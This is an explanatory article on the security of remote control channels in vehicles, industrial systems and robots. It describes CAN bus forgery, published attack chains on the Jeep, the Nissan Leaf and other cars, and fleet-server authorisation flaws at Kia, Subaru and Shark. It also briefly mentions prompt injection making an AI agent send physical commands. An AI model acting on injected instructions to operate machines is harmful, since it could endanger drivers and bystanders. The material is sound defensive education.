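# Security of Remote Control Channels in AI Systems That Operate Physical Infrastructure

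## What a remote control channel is and how AI systems use one

A control channel is any path by which a message can change what a physical machine does. Examples include the wire that carries a brake pedal's position to a brake computer, the cellular link a manufacturer uses to send new software to a car, and the satellite signal a drone uses to work out where it is. A machine is remotely reachable if it can receive messages from someone who has no physical access to it. The security of remote control channels concerns who can send such messages and what stops the harmful ones.

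Plants, pipelines and power grids run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. Early OT was isolated and used specialised hardware with proprietary protocols. In its 2023 guide to OT security, the US standards institute NIST describes how cheap Ethernet, Internet Protocol and wireless equipment is replacing that hardware, which lets companies supervise sites remotely but leaves the sites far less isolated. Cars changed in a similar way. A cable or hydraulic line used to connect the pedal to the engine or the brakes. Many cars now have electronics that read the pedal and drive a motor, so any message the electronics accept can control the motor.

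AI systems now operate at several points along these paths. Their position matters a good deal for security, and understanding why requires some control engineering.

### The control loop

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as a car's speed. A computer called a controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the value the machine should hold. It then sends a command to an actuator, the part that moves or switches something, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the change, and the loop repeats. According to NIST, each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

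In symbols:

$$u = f(r, y)$$

Here $y$ is the sensor reading, $r$ the setpoint, $f$ the controller's program and $u$ the command to the actuator. The simplest cruise control would use $u = K(r - y)$, where $K$ is a fixed number. If the driver sets 100 km/h and the sensor reads 96, the throttle opens in proportion to the 4 km/h difference. Real controllers add more terms but have the same basic form. Loops can also be nested. In adaptive cruise control, an outer loop monitors the distance to the car ahead and sets the target speed for the inner loop.

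Some machines run in an open loop, meaning that no sensor reading corrects what they do. A horn, for example, sounds when a command arrives. In other systems, the readings go to a person, who might send a guard to a forced door or switch on extra cooling in a hot server room. NIST also counts these human-in-the-loop systems as operational technology (OT).

### Four kinds of channel

An outsider who can change any of the four symbols has some control over the machine, so there are four kinds of control channel. Tesla's public interface for its cars involves all four. *Vehicle Commands*, Tesla's reference for developers, lists several dozen commands a program can send to a car.

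A direct command supplies $u$, such as an instruction to unlock the doors, open the trunk, start the car, or sound the horn. The effect is almost immediate, so someone near the machine may notice it.

Changing a setting moves $r$ or some limit around it. Through Tesla's interface, a program can lower the charge limit, reduce the charging current or cap the car's speed. Such changes are easy to underrate because they can go unnoticed. If someone lowers the charge limit at night, the owner finds out the next morning, when the car lacks the range for the trip.

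A software update replaces $f$. This is the broadest of the four powers because whoever writes the controller's program decides how it treats every later command, setting and reading. Tesla's interface lets outside developers control only the timing of an update. They can schedule it and cancel it during the countdown, but they cannot cancel it after installation begins.

Sensor data, which supplies $y$, can act as a control channel even though it hardly looks like one. If a car is doing 100 but its speed controller receives a reading of 80, the controller will calculate correctly and open the throttle. Readings can also come from outside the machine. On some Tesla models, the command to close the windows must include the user's latitude and longitude, to ensure that the user is within range of the car, so a position reported from outside helps determine whether a motor in the door runs.

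### One horn command, from phone to car

*Advancing Vulnerability Discovery Amid Automotive Innovation* (Li and Yang, 2024) describes how a remote command to sound the horn reaches a connected car. The owner's phone sends the command through the nearest cell site to the manufacturer's fleet server, which can send commands or updates to many machines. The fleet server relays it to the telematics unit, the vehicle computer that holds the cellular connection, and the telematics unit directs it to the component that controls the horn.

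Tesla's developer documents describe how an outside company enrols its app before the app can send commands to a car. The developer generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on the app's website. The developer then asks the customer for permissions and sends a pairing request. The car keeps a list of public keys it trusts. If the request to add a key arrives over Bluetooth, the owner must tap a key card on the centre console and confirm on the car's screen, according to the documentation for Tesla's command library on pkg.go.dev, a site for software packages.

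1. The owner presses the horn button. The app already holds a token, a piece of data showing which permissions the owner granted, and it sends the request to a relay program, the command proxy.
2. The proxy enforces those permissions and signs the command with the app's key.
3. The fleet server takes the signed command and forwards it over the cellular network to the car.
4. The car checks that it recognises the key, that nobody has altered the message, that the message has not expired and that it is not a replay of an old one. It also checks its own state, because the horn command works only when the car is in park.
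5. The order crosses the car's internal wiring, in many cars a CAN bus (the shared wire on which a vehicle's controllers exchange short messages), and the horn sounds.

Tesla's library documentation on pkg.go.dev (2024) calls "signs", the word used in step 2, a misnomer. The app and the car each combine their own private key with the other's public key to derive the same 128-bit secret, which an eavesdropper who has seen only the public keys cannot feasibly compute. The app calculates a short tag from this secret and the message. The car repeats the calculation, and the tags will not match if the message has changed on the way. The command is deliberately left readable to the proxy, which must read it to enforce permissions.

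### The security terms

Authentication means establishing who sent a message. In the horn command, the car authenticates a key and the server authenticates an account, but neither verifies the person using them. Li and Yang, who work for the car-security firm VicOne, demonstrated this gap using a login for an account tied to a vehicle on the other side of the world. The login let them try commands such as reading the state of the doors and starting the vehicle. The demonstration was controlled, and VicOne sells protection against such attacks, but the general point doesn't depend on their evidence, because a system that checks only a password accepts anyone who has it. Li and Yang recommend a second login factor and alerts to the owner when requests come from far away.

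Integrity means a message arrives as its sender wrote it. If someone changed "sound the horn" to "unlock the doors" in transit, the message's authentication tag would no longer match and the car would reject the command.

Availability means that the channel works when someone needs it. A car in an underground garage may never receive the horn command. A slow connection is more awkward because, as Tesla warns, when a request times out, the developer cannot easily tell whether the car has already carried it out. Most commands are safe to repeat, such as setting the charge limit to 80%, but a second horn command may sound the horn twice. That is a nuisance, but the same uncertainty would be more serious with a command that moves a robot arm by ten centimetres.

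A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider can send data to it or take data from it. For the horn, this includes the login page, the developer's storage for the private key, the proxy, the fleet server's interface, the cellular link and the car's Bluetooth radio. Theft of the private key would be worse than a breach at most of the other points, because the thief could produce tags that the car accepts as genuine. Tesla tells developers to keep such keys in dedicated key-management services or hardware, and never to send them across a network.

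A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The horn command crosses one when it enters the fleet server from the public internet, and another when it passes from the telematics unit to the car's internal network. The system should check data at these boundaries because equipment further in often cannot.

### Why a machine is not an office computer

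Physical damage from an attack, such as a crushed hand or a burst pipe, can't be reversed by restoring a backup, as a deleted spreadsheet can. Physical effects also depend on the state of the world when the command arrives. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one of the main reasons why robots and vehicles are hard to secure. The same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another, so a check on the command alone will miss some of the danger. Tesla's rule that the car must be in park before the horn will sound remotely is a small example of checking the state as well.

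A control loop usually moves little data but needs it on time, whereas an office network can tolerate delay as long as plenty of data gets through. A security measure that adds an unpredictable pause can therefore disrupt the process it protects. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. Even access control must let operators act in an emergency.

Then there is age. NIST gives office equipment a life of three to five years and OT 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. Many older systems lack encryption, error logging or even password protection, and their processors may have no capacity to spare for adding them. Cars show a mild version of the same thing. Tesla does not require its signing proxy for Model S and Model X cars from before 2021, presumably because the older cars predate the signed protocol, so two generations of security share the road. (Most business vehicles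 are exempt as well, for which age cannot be the whole reason.)

Many industrial processes run continuously, and their operators plan outages days or weeks ahead, so they often can't fix a faulty computer by simply restarting it. An unplanned outage can also spread to other systems. NIST describes how a blackout could start with the failure of the microwave links that a power company uses to monitor and control its grid. In this scenario, the loss of monitoring and control takes a large generating unit offline, and a transmission substation loses power. The resulting imbalance causes further failures across the grid, which stop water treatment and pipelines that need electricity. An attacker may therefore be able to cause harm just by cutting the channel, without forging any commands.

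### Where AI sits in the path

The broadest official account of AI in industrial control is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote it with other US agencies and the cybersecurity authorities of six other countries. The guidance sorts AI uses by the Purdue model, a standard ranking of plant equipment from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. An AI system can take one of three places in the control loop.

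An AI model can be the controller. Engineers call this a learned policy, meaning that the function $f$ that turns readings into actions comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. According to CISA, by December 2025 some modern PLCs (programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers that run most industrial processes) were running small pre-trained models for jobs such as load balancing and maintaining a known safe state. Robotics has gone much further, with models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA that take camera images and a written instruction and produce the robot's movements. Ma and colleagues report that robot arms damaged equipment when they misread instructions like "move quickly" and applied too much force or chose unstable grips. They give these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that the failure happens but not how often. Using camera images also matters for security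 because the readings $y$ now include everything in the camera's view, which makes the sensor channel much larger.

An AI system can also sit above the controller, as a supervisory system that chooses settings while conventional code runs the fast control loop. In much of what CISA describes, a person still makes the decision, and models only monitor for early signs of equipment trouble, forecast maintenance or recommend an action to an operator. In 2025 equipment vendors were also building AI into their devices, including models that predict how a power grid's frequency will move. CISA advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay. It also warns that operators who rely on AI can miss problems that the AI misses and lose the skill to run the plant by hand. An operator who approves every recommendation has in practice let the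 model choose the setting $r$.

The third place is outside the machine, at the sender's end of the channel. An AI agent is a system built on a language or multimodal model that chooses actions and carries them out through tool calls, which are structured requests that make other software do something. An owner could connect an agent to the horn interface without changing the car, because the proxy accepts requests from any program that holds the right token and key. The car would still verify the key, the tag, the expiry time and the gear, but it would not check why the agent made the request. The agent might have made it because of prompt injection, in which someone places text or images in the agent's input so that it treats them as instructions.

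Honest mistakes travel over the same channel. Ma and colleagues report that agents driven by language models have produced plans that read sensibly but were physically dangerous, such as steering into a restricted zone or switching on tools in an unsafe order. Each step in such a plan could carry a valid signature. CISA is firmer about this use than about any other, saying that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

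## From a car's modem to its brakes

After the car had checked the key, the tag and the expiry time, the horn command made its last hop over the car's internal wiring. That wiring was originally designed without any checks of its own. The controllers for the brakes, engine and steering often sit on the same wires as the horn or one hop away, so someone who gets past the modem may be able to reach them too. Since 2010, researchers have studied how far such an attacker can get.

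### How the CAN bus works

On a CAN (Controller Area Network) bus, a controller sends a short message over a shared pair of wires, and every other controller receives it. The message starts with an identifier for its subject, such as wheel speed. The data follow, at most eight bytes in the classic version, and then check bits that reveal whether electrical noise has garbled the message. Ordinary messages carry no address, so each controller uses the identifiers to pick out the messages it needs and ignores the rest.

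The identifier also sets a message's priority. The wires can carry only one message at a time, and when two controllers send different bits at once, the 0 overrides the 1. Suppose the brake controller starts a message with identifier 0010 at the same instant as the radio starts one with 0110. (Real identifiers have 11 or 29 bits.) Both send 0 first, so neither detects a conflict. Then the brake controller sends 0 and the radio sends 1, but the radio reads 0 on the wires, so it stops and waits. The brake message goes through undamaged. Lower identifiers have higher priority, so engineers give them to the most urgent messages.

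Nothing in the message proves who sent it. If it carries the wheel-speed identifier, the other controllers treat it as wheel speed, even if a compromised radio sent it. The check bits don't prevent forgery, because any sender can compute them. The genuine controller keeps sending, which complicates the forgery because the receivers get true and false readings in turn. A forger can also block other traffic by sending low-numbered messages without pause, because the priority rule lets those messages go first.

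Most cars have several buses. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy et al., 2011), citing people in the industry, reports that the usual reasons were bandwidth and ease of integration rather than security. Some controllers sit on two buses and pass messages between them. Controllers are also designed to accept new software over the bus, because garages update them that way. On the car that the team studied, an attacker who had compromised the CD player could therefore reprogram a controller that connected two buses and use it to reach the second one.

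### The founding studies

Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, showed in 2010 that a computer connected to the bus of a complete car could send messages that falsified the speedometer, killed the engine, and applied or released individual brakes whatever the driver did. The car was probably a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu, according to Valasek and Miller's *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015). Critics replied that anyone who can plug a computer into a car can also cut its brake lines.

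Checkoway and colleagues, including Koscher and others from the first study, called this criticism justified and set out to attack a car without the cable. They extracted the software from the parts of a moderately priced sedan with fewer than 30 controllers, looked for errors in it, and built complete attacks, finding four ways in.

First, the team altered a music file so that it played normally on a PC but made the car's CD player send messages of their choosing on the bus. Second, the device that mechanics plug into the car's diagnostic port to test and update controllers accepted connections from anyone on the workshop's network. Code planted in one such device could infect every car it was plugged into and spread to other devices of the same kind.

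The third way into the car was Bluetooth. An attacker could use a malicious app on a phone that the owner had already paired with the car. Without such a phone, an attacker could stay near the running car and guess the pairing code, which took about ten hours on average. In three trials, the team needed 13.5 hours, 12.5 hours, and 15 minutes.

The researchers' fourth way in was a phone call. The telematics unit hung up on callers who had not authenticated within 12 seconds, but the attack took about 14 seconds to transmit. So they examined the authentication, found an error in it, and got through after an average of about 128 calls. In both the Bluetooth and the cellular attack, the exploitable error was in custom code that connected a purchased component to the rest of the unit. Errors plausibly collect in such code because the supplier of the component and the maker of the unit can each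 assume that the other has checked the incoming data.

All four routes led to complete control of the car's systems. To test control at a distance, the team compromised two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and had both respond to a single command, which for safety only sounded a chime. They also had the telematics unit unlock a car, start it and bypass its immobiliser so that an accomplice could drive it. The accomplice drove only forward and backward because the team did not want to break the steering lock. They considered theft and eavesdropping the practical risks, called mass sabotage of brakes highly speculative, and knew of no real-world attacks.

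Neither paper named the car or described the attacks in full. Charlie Miller, then at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive published more detail about their attacks. They had earlier controlled a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius from inside the vehicles, and Toyota had responded that it and the industry were focused on preventing wireless attacks from outside. They then compared the network designs of many vehicles and picked the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which had a large attack surface, a simple internal network and many computer-controlled driving features, and also fitted their budget.

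The Jeep's head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen, was connected to both of the car's CAN buses. After taking it over, the attackers still could not send messages on either bus, because a second chip handled the bus traffic. Valasek and Miller replaced that chip's software with their own version, which removed the last barrier in the network between the radio and the brakes. Fortune (2015), quoting the magazine *Wired*, reported that the pair's commands, sent from miles away, reached the dashboard functions, steering, brakes and transmission of a Jeep on the highway. One test ended with the car in a ditch, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hackers hijack Jeep Cherokee* (2015).

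Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015). Valasek's biography for the USENIX conference talk *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack* puts the number at 1.5 million. The objection that an attacker would need physical access was no longer convincing, at least for cars built like this Jeep.

### Where later cars stop the chain

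These attacks follow the same four steps. The attacker gets in through a radio or modem, takes over the infotainment or telematics unit, crosses whatever separates that unit from the driving controllers, and sends a message on the bus. In the 2011 study, the telematics unit was connected to every bus, so an attacker who controlled it had almost nothing to cross. In the Jeep, the barrier was a single chip whose software could be replaced.

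Later designs add a gateway, a computer that joins the car's buses and passes only approved messages between them. It is meant to stop the attack at this third step, but there is little detailed public evidence on how well gateways resist attack. *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* (Evdokimov and Motspan, 2025) provides some for one car built in 2020. Evdokimov and Motspan work with PCAutomotive, which sells security testing to carmakers, and built their test bench from parts bought on eBay and at a Budapest junkyard.

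They entered over Bluetooth. The car had to be showing its pairing menu, but nobody had to approve the connection. An error in the Bluetooth software then gave them full control of the infotainment computer, and a flaw in its processor's start-up code, known since 2017, let them keep that control after a restart. They could then send instructions over the internet through the car's cellular connection, so they no longer needed to be near it.

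Sending messages on the bus was harder than it had been on the Jeep. The Leaf also had a second chip between the infotainment computer and the bus, but this one accepted only signed software and passed on only messages from an approved list. The researchers couldn't replace the chip's software, but they found a memory error in the existing version that let them send any message on the infotainment bus.

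The gateway blocked most of what the researchers could send, but it let diagnostic messages through to the other main buses, including those for the chassis and driver assistance. Diagnostic messages are the commands that a garage's equipment uses to test parts. The researchers used them to operate the mirrors, door locks, horn, wipers, lights and steering wheel. Electrek (2025) reported that the wheel turned while the car was moving. The attack did not reach the throttle or the brakes, according to Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025), and the researchers' own list includes neither.

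So the Leaf attack did reach an important driving function. Fixing such flaws can also be slow. PCAutomotive sent its findings to Nissan in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed them in January 2024. Eight months later Bosch, whose software runs on the infotainment unit, replied that Nissan had told it nothing about them. The researchers' timeline runs to March 2025 and gives no date for a patch.

Attackers can get into a car through its modem. Kaspersky (2024) announced serious flaws in chips from Unisoc, which makes processors for phones, tablets and vehicles. Securelist's *God Mode On*, a shortened version of Kaspersky ICS CERT's *God Mode On* (2025), describes how researchers exploited the flaws in the head unit of a Chinese car. A single malformed packet let the researchers run their own code on the modem, and the attack worked early in a connection, before the cellular network's protections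 had started.

In this chip, the modem's processor shared a piece of silicon with the one that handles apps and user data. The researchers crossed from the first to the second through a hidden hardware component with direct access to memory, even though engineers usually assume that a break-in at the modem can't spread to a separate processor. They then ran the video game Doom on the dashboard screen. Securelist does not report that they sent any messages to the brakes, steering or engine. The demonstration covers the first two steps of the chain and does not show whether the car's gateway would have stopped the rest.

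Results from Pwn2Own Automotive, a contest that pays researchers for attacks on car equipment, suggest how common such footholds are. On the first day of the January 2026 contest, 30 entries produced 37 previously unknown flaws (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, 2026). Over three days, entrants found 76 flaws and won $1,047,000 (Childs, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, 2026). The successful first-day attacks hit car chargers and infotainment systems from Tesla, Sony and Alpine (Help Net Security, *Tesla, Sony, and Alpine systems compromised on day one of Pwn2Own Automotive*, 2026). None of these reports describes an attack that reached a driving function, but this is weak evidence that the gateways stop such attacks, because an entrant can win by taking over a head unit alone.

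An electric car may exchange data with its charger over the cable, so a compromised charger could become a way into every car that plugs in, as Checkoway and colleagues noted in 2011. Owners add other ways in when they plug cellular gadgets into the diagnostic port. *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (Foster and Koscher, 2015) reports that Ian Foster analysed these gadgets and found that security was often an afterthought in some of them. An attacker can also get in through a company's servers, as Kaspersky did in another study.

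A determined attacker can probably take over some head units, so most of the protection has to come from what lies between the head unit and the brakes.

### Filtering and separation

A gateway filter is a table that lists, for each pair of buses, the identifiers that may cross from one to the other. It is cheap, fast and easy to test, and on the Leaf it put nearly all ordinary messages out of the attackers' reach. But a filter that checks only the identifier and the bus of origin cannot distinguish a mechanic's diagnostic message from an attacker's. This is a problem because diagnostic messages are designed to make parts move on request. The Jeep attacks on the engine, brakes and steering used them too.

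Carmakers could tighten the rule by having the gateway accept diagnostic commands only from the physical diagnostic port, or only when the car is parked, much as Tesla's remote horn works only in park. The port restriction would prevent the manufacturer from running the same tests remotely, and attackers could still get in through the garage's equipment.

Physical separation is a stronger protection, because no message can pass between the infotainment unit and the driving controllers if no wire connects them, directly or through a gateway. But drivers like features that need the two to communicate. Checkoway and colleagues mention radios that grow louder with speed and seat belts that tighten when the car predicts a crash. A one-way link would be enough for the radio, which only needs to receive the car's speed, but not for remote start or unlocking, which require a message from outside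 to start the engine or release the locks.

Driver assistance adds to the problem by putting steering under computer control. In 2011, Checkoway and colleagues listed steering among the last functions without such control, except in some cars with automatic parking. Lane keeping and automatic parking changed that because, as Valasek and Miller point out, the steering controller then had to accept commands over the bus. No network design can remove the path from the cameras to the wheels, because a car needs it to steer itself.

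### Message authentication

The remaining remedy is to add proof of origin to bus messages, which originally had none. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, specifies a scheme for this called Secure Onboard Communication. As with the tag on Tesla's horn command, the sender and receiver each compute a code from the message and a shared secret key. The code also covers a freshness counter, which both sides increase with each message. If an attacker records a genuine "release the brakes" message and replays it later, the counter will have increased and the old code will no longer match.

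Space is the main difficulty. A full authentication code is typically 128 bits (16 bytes), but a classic CAN message holds only eight bytes of data. The sender therefore transmits only part of the code, and usually only the last few bits of the counter. One of AUTOSAR's standard profiles uses 24 bits of code and 8 bits of counter, which together take up half of the eight bytes.

Shortening the code makes guessing easier. There are $2^{24}$ possible codes, or 16,777,216, so a single random guess succeeds with a probability of about 0.00000006, or one in 17 million. If each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in a million tries is

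$$P = 1 - (1 - 2^{-24})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.058$$

or nearly 6%. That sounds alarming for a brake command. A common bus speed is 500,000 bits a second, enough for roughly 4,000 full-length messages, so a million guesses would take about four minutes if the attacker used the entire bus. That would drown out the car's normal traffic, and someone would notice. At a more discreet 100 guesses a second, the attempt would take almost three hours.

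A correct guess would also get only one message accepted, and many controllers repeat their genuine messages many times a second. The 24-bit code is therefore a reasonable compromise, provided that the receiver counts failures and responds long before they reach a million. If it only discards bad messages, the attacker can keep guessing for as long as the car is running.

Authentication does not change the priority rule, so a compromised controller can still block genuine messages by flooding the bus with high-priority ones, even if every receiver rejects them. Sender and receiver also share the same secret key, so any controller that can check a code can produce one. If ten controllers share a key to check wheel-speed messages, an attacker who breaks into any of them can forge those messages. Separate keys for each pair of controllers would fix this, but a broadcast message would then need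 a code for every receiver, and there is no room for that many.

Authentication does little once an attacker controls the sending controller. That controller holds the key and computes a correct code for whatever the attacker wants to send. The receiver's check passes because the message did come from the right computer and nobody changed it on the way. The damage is then limited to what that controller has permission to order. For a telematics unit this might mean unlocking doors, but for a driver-assistance controller it includes steering.

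In the Leaf attack, the researchers sent their steering command to the driver-assistance controller, which presumably passed an order on to the steering controller. Even if every message between those two had carried a perfect code, the codes would have been valid during the attack, because the controller that obeyed the false garage test was also the one authorized to steer. To refuse the order, the steering controller would have had to check whether a steering test was plausible while the car was moving.

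## Fleet servers and remote operators

The Leaf's steering wheel turned because the controller that relayed the command was authorized to issue it. The same weakness exists one level up, at the fleet server. If an attacker gets the server to send an unlock command, the command reaches the car over the usual connection with valid credentials, and the doors open. Stricter checks on the car's internal wiring would not prevent this, because every part of the car is working correctly.

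An attacker who gets into a head unit over Bluetooth controls one car, but a fleet server can reach every connected car the company has sold. Some staff accounts have the same reach because support workers have to help whichever owner calls, so one stolen login can expose the whole fleet.

Authorisation determines what an authenticated sender may do, and to which machine. In several of the cases below, the server identified the account behind each request but never checked whether that account had any right to the machine.

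### One account, every car

In June 2024 a group of security researchers found that they could take over a Kia if they knew its license plate. Curry's *Hacking Kia* explains that the company had one website for owners and another for dealers, who used theirs to link a newly sold car to its buyer. Anyone could register on the dealer site the same way owners registered on theirs, and Kia's servers then treated that person as a dealer.

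The researchers then logged in as a dealer, looked up the owner's name and contact details, demoted the owner to a secondary user, and made themselves the main account holder. After that, the car accepted their commands. The attack took about 30 seconds, worked whether or not the owner subscribed to Kia's connected services, and sent the owner no notification.

Curry doesn't say how many vehicles were affected. He writes that the attack worked on almost any Kia made after 2013, but his list of models supports a narrower claim. On every version he lists from model years 2022 to 2025, an attacker could locate the car, work the locks and sound the horn. The attacker could also start the engine on nearly all of them and access a camera on some. Older cars varied a lot. A 2020 Telluride exposed most of the same functions, a 2019 Stinger GT1 exposed only its location, and a 2019 Forte S was unaffected.

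Five months later, Sam Curry and Shubham Shah got into Subaru's connected-car service, Starlink. Curry writes in *Hacking Subaru* that he first tried the owners' app and found it well secured. He then looked for employee websites, expecting them to have broader powers. The Starlink staff site let a visitor reset an employee's password without proving any connection to that employee. It also asked for a second login factor, but only the web page enforced this, and the server answered requests without it.

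The employee account could start, stop, lock, unlock and locate cars across the United States, Canada and Japan. It also gave access to a year of location history for each car, accurate to five metres, and Curry exported 1,600 positions for his mother's Impreza. With a friend's permission, the pair added themselves as users of her car and unlocked it, and she received no notification of either action. Curry again gives no number of vehicles. He tried the commands on very few cars, so his claim about three countries is based mainly on what the staff site let him look up.

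Neither write-up describes any control over steering or brakes, and "stop" presumably means switching off an engine that someone started remotely. The practical dangers were theft and stalking. Subaru fixed its flaw about 16 hours after the first report, while Kia took two months to confirm that it had fixed its own. Curry reports that nobody exploited either flaw maliciously, though for Kia this is the company's own finding. His broader complaint is harder to fix. An employee in Texas can look up a driver in California as part of routine work, so an intruder doing the same from that employee's account would not look unusual.

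Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) describes an audit that got into a car through its manufacturer's telematics system. The researchers started with a contractor's wiki that was open to the internet. A previously unknown flaw in the wiki software exposed a list of users and their scrambled passwords, some of which were weak enough to guess. The researchers used these to log in to the contractor's issue tracker, which held configuration details for the manufacturer's telematics servers and more scrambled passwords. A misconfigured firewall had left the servers exposed, and on one of them the researchers found a second contractor's credentials, which gave them full control of the telematics system.

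They could then send modified software to the telematics unit in a car, and from there reach the CAN bus, the engine and the transmission. According to Kaspersky, an attacker could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine while the car was moving. The flaw gave access to all the connected vehicles of one manufacturer, but Kaspersky names neither the manufacturer nor the number of vehicles, so outsiders can't check the claim. If the claim is right, this flaw allowed much more than the ones at Kia and Subaru, because attackers could write their own commands instead of being limited to those on an owner's or employee's menu.

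In Tesla's command scheme, the fleet server does not hold an outside app's private key, so an intruder on the server could delay or block that app's commands but could not forge them. This protection would be of little use if the intruder could also send the car new software.

### The same mistake in a vacuum cleaner

Fleet servers also run household robots. Each connected Shark vacuum carries a digital certificate, a file that proves its identity to the company's servers, which run on Amazon's cloud. In 2026 a researcher known as tokay0 found that he could use a certificate taken from one vacuum to send commands to others in the same Amazon region, a group of data centres that serves one part of the world. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that he tested this on two vacuums he had bought. He gained control of the second and, on models with the hardware,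 could get the live camera feed, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

He also watched one region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers, of which about 674,000 sent replies of a kind associated with the command feature. These figures count the machines he could see, and he took over only his own. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes a professional tester, Edwin Shuttleworth, who calls the flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The server correctly identified the vacuum making the request but then let it command other vacuums.

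SharkNinja, the manufacturer, says it has completely fixed the problem. Because the flaw was on a server, the company could repair it in the cloud, and owners had nothing to install. The repair wasn't quick. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, tokay0 first reported the flaw on 1 March. He recorded the fix on 20 July, apparently the day he published.

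*Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (Schneier, 2026) describes an owner who tried to control his own DJI Romo vacuum and ended up in control of 7,000 around the world. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that until July 2026, a cloud service run by Unitree, which makes humanoid robots, would give a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. A hijacked vacuum is mostly a threat to privacy, but a hijacked walking robot can hurt someone.

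### Why one signing key is not enough

A machine's main defence against a forged update is a digital signature. The manufacturer computes the signature from the update and a private key. The machine checks it with the matching public key, installed at the factory, and the check fails if anyone has changed the update. In the Kaspersky audit, modified software reached the telematics unit anyway. Kaspersky advised the manufacturer to make sure its units verify commands, which suggests such a check was missing or weak.

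Criminals have also started using this channel. ThaiCERT's *Malware Hijacks Android Car Head Units* (2026) relays a Kaspersky report on malware that reached head units through their update mechanism. Kaspersky calls this the first documented case of its kind. The attackers mainly used the malware to commit advertising fraud and route other people's internet traffic through the cars.

Cars need different updates depending on their model, parts and existing software, so a server has to put together instructions for each one. If a single key signs all the instructions and is stored on that server, anyone who breaks in can sign whatever they like. If the key is kept offline in a safe instead, the server can't use it to sign instructions for thousands of cars a day.

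Uptane, an open design for vehicle updates by researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute, solves this with two sources of signed information.

1. The image repository lists every piece of software the manufacturer has approved, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each. People sign this list with keys that they keep offline.
2. The director repository knows what each car has installed and tells that car which software to fetch. It answers cars one at a time, so its signing key has to be online.
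3. The car's main update controller downloads both sets of information. It installs the software only if the director has chosen it, the image repository has approved it, and the fingerprints match.

An intruder who takes over the director can choose software for a million cars, but only from the approved list, because the keys that approve new software are offline. Old software with known flaws might still be on that list, so the car also rejects any version older than the one it has. An intruder who steals only the image repository's keys can approve malicious software but cannot tell a car to install it.

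Each repository also divides its signing among four roles. The root role lists the keys for the other three and can replace a stolen one. The targets role signs the fingerprints. The snapshot role signs a list of which files belong together, so that nobody can combine an old file with a new one. The timestamp role signs a statement of what is current, which soon expires, so a car can detect the problem if someone blocks new updates to keep it on flawed software.

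A role can require several signatures. If it needs two out of three keys, and a thief has an independent probability $p$ of getting each one, the probability of getting enough is

$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

With $p = 0.01$, this probability is about 0.0003, roughly 1/34 of the probability that a single key is stolen. The independence assumption matters a good deal, because three keys kept in the same drawer offer little more protection than one.

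Some small controllers lack the computing power for the full procedure, so Uptane lets them check only the director's signature and rely on the car's main update controller for the rest. A bigger limitation is that Uptane verifies only that the manufacturer approved an update, so it offers no protection if the manufacturer approves a harmful one.

### The manufacturer's own access

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo area, tested how much access manufacturers have to their buses. It took two electric buses underground, away from outside signals. One was a new model from the Chinese company Yutong and the other a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network for software updates and diagnostics, and that this access included the control system for the battery and power supply. It concluded that Yutong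 could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

Yutong replied that it complies with the laws and standards of the places where its vehicles operate. It said that it stores data from its European vehicles, encrypted, in a Frankfurt data centre, uses the data for maintenance and improvements, and lets nobody view it without the customer's permission. This reply addresses privacy, but Ruter's main finding was about what the update channel could do. Ruter reported no misuse. It had also compared a connected bus with an unconnected one, so the test provides little evidence about differences between Chinese and European manufacturers. Any company that can remotely update a vehicle's power controls has much the same ability as Yutong.

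Signatures can't remove that ability, because the manufacturer legitimately holds the keys. The operator can add its own barrier, and Ruter said it would develop firewalls to keep control local and set stricter security requirements for future purchases. But the operator then has to judge, or at least delay, updates that may contain urgent safety fixes.

The United States restricts who may supply the equipment. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bars the import and sale of passenger cars if the software that connects them to the outside world or drives them automatically comes from companies that China or Russia own, control or can direct. The software ban applies from the 2027 model year, and a similar ban on connectivity hardware begins with the 2030 model year. Carmakers with such ties may not sell cars with this technology in the United States, even if they build them there.

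The best argument for the rule is that a government may be able to order a company to sign a harmful update, which the car would then accept as genuine. No technical check in the car fully solves this. But the flaws at Kia and Subaru had nothing to do with a supplier's nationality, and attackers could have exploited them just as easily after the ban. The rule also leaves out vehicles above 10,000 pounds, so it would not cover a city bus like the one Ruter tested.

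### Remote advice and remote driving

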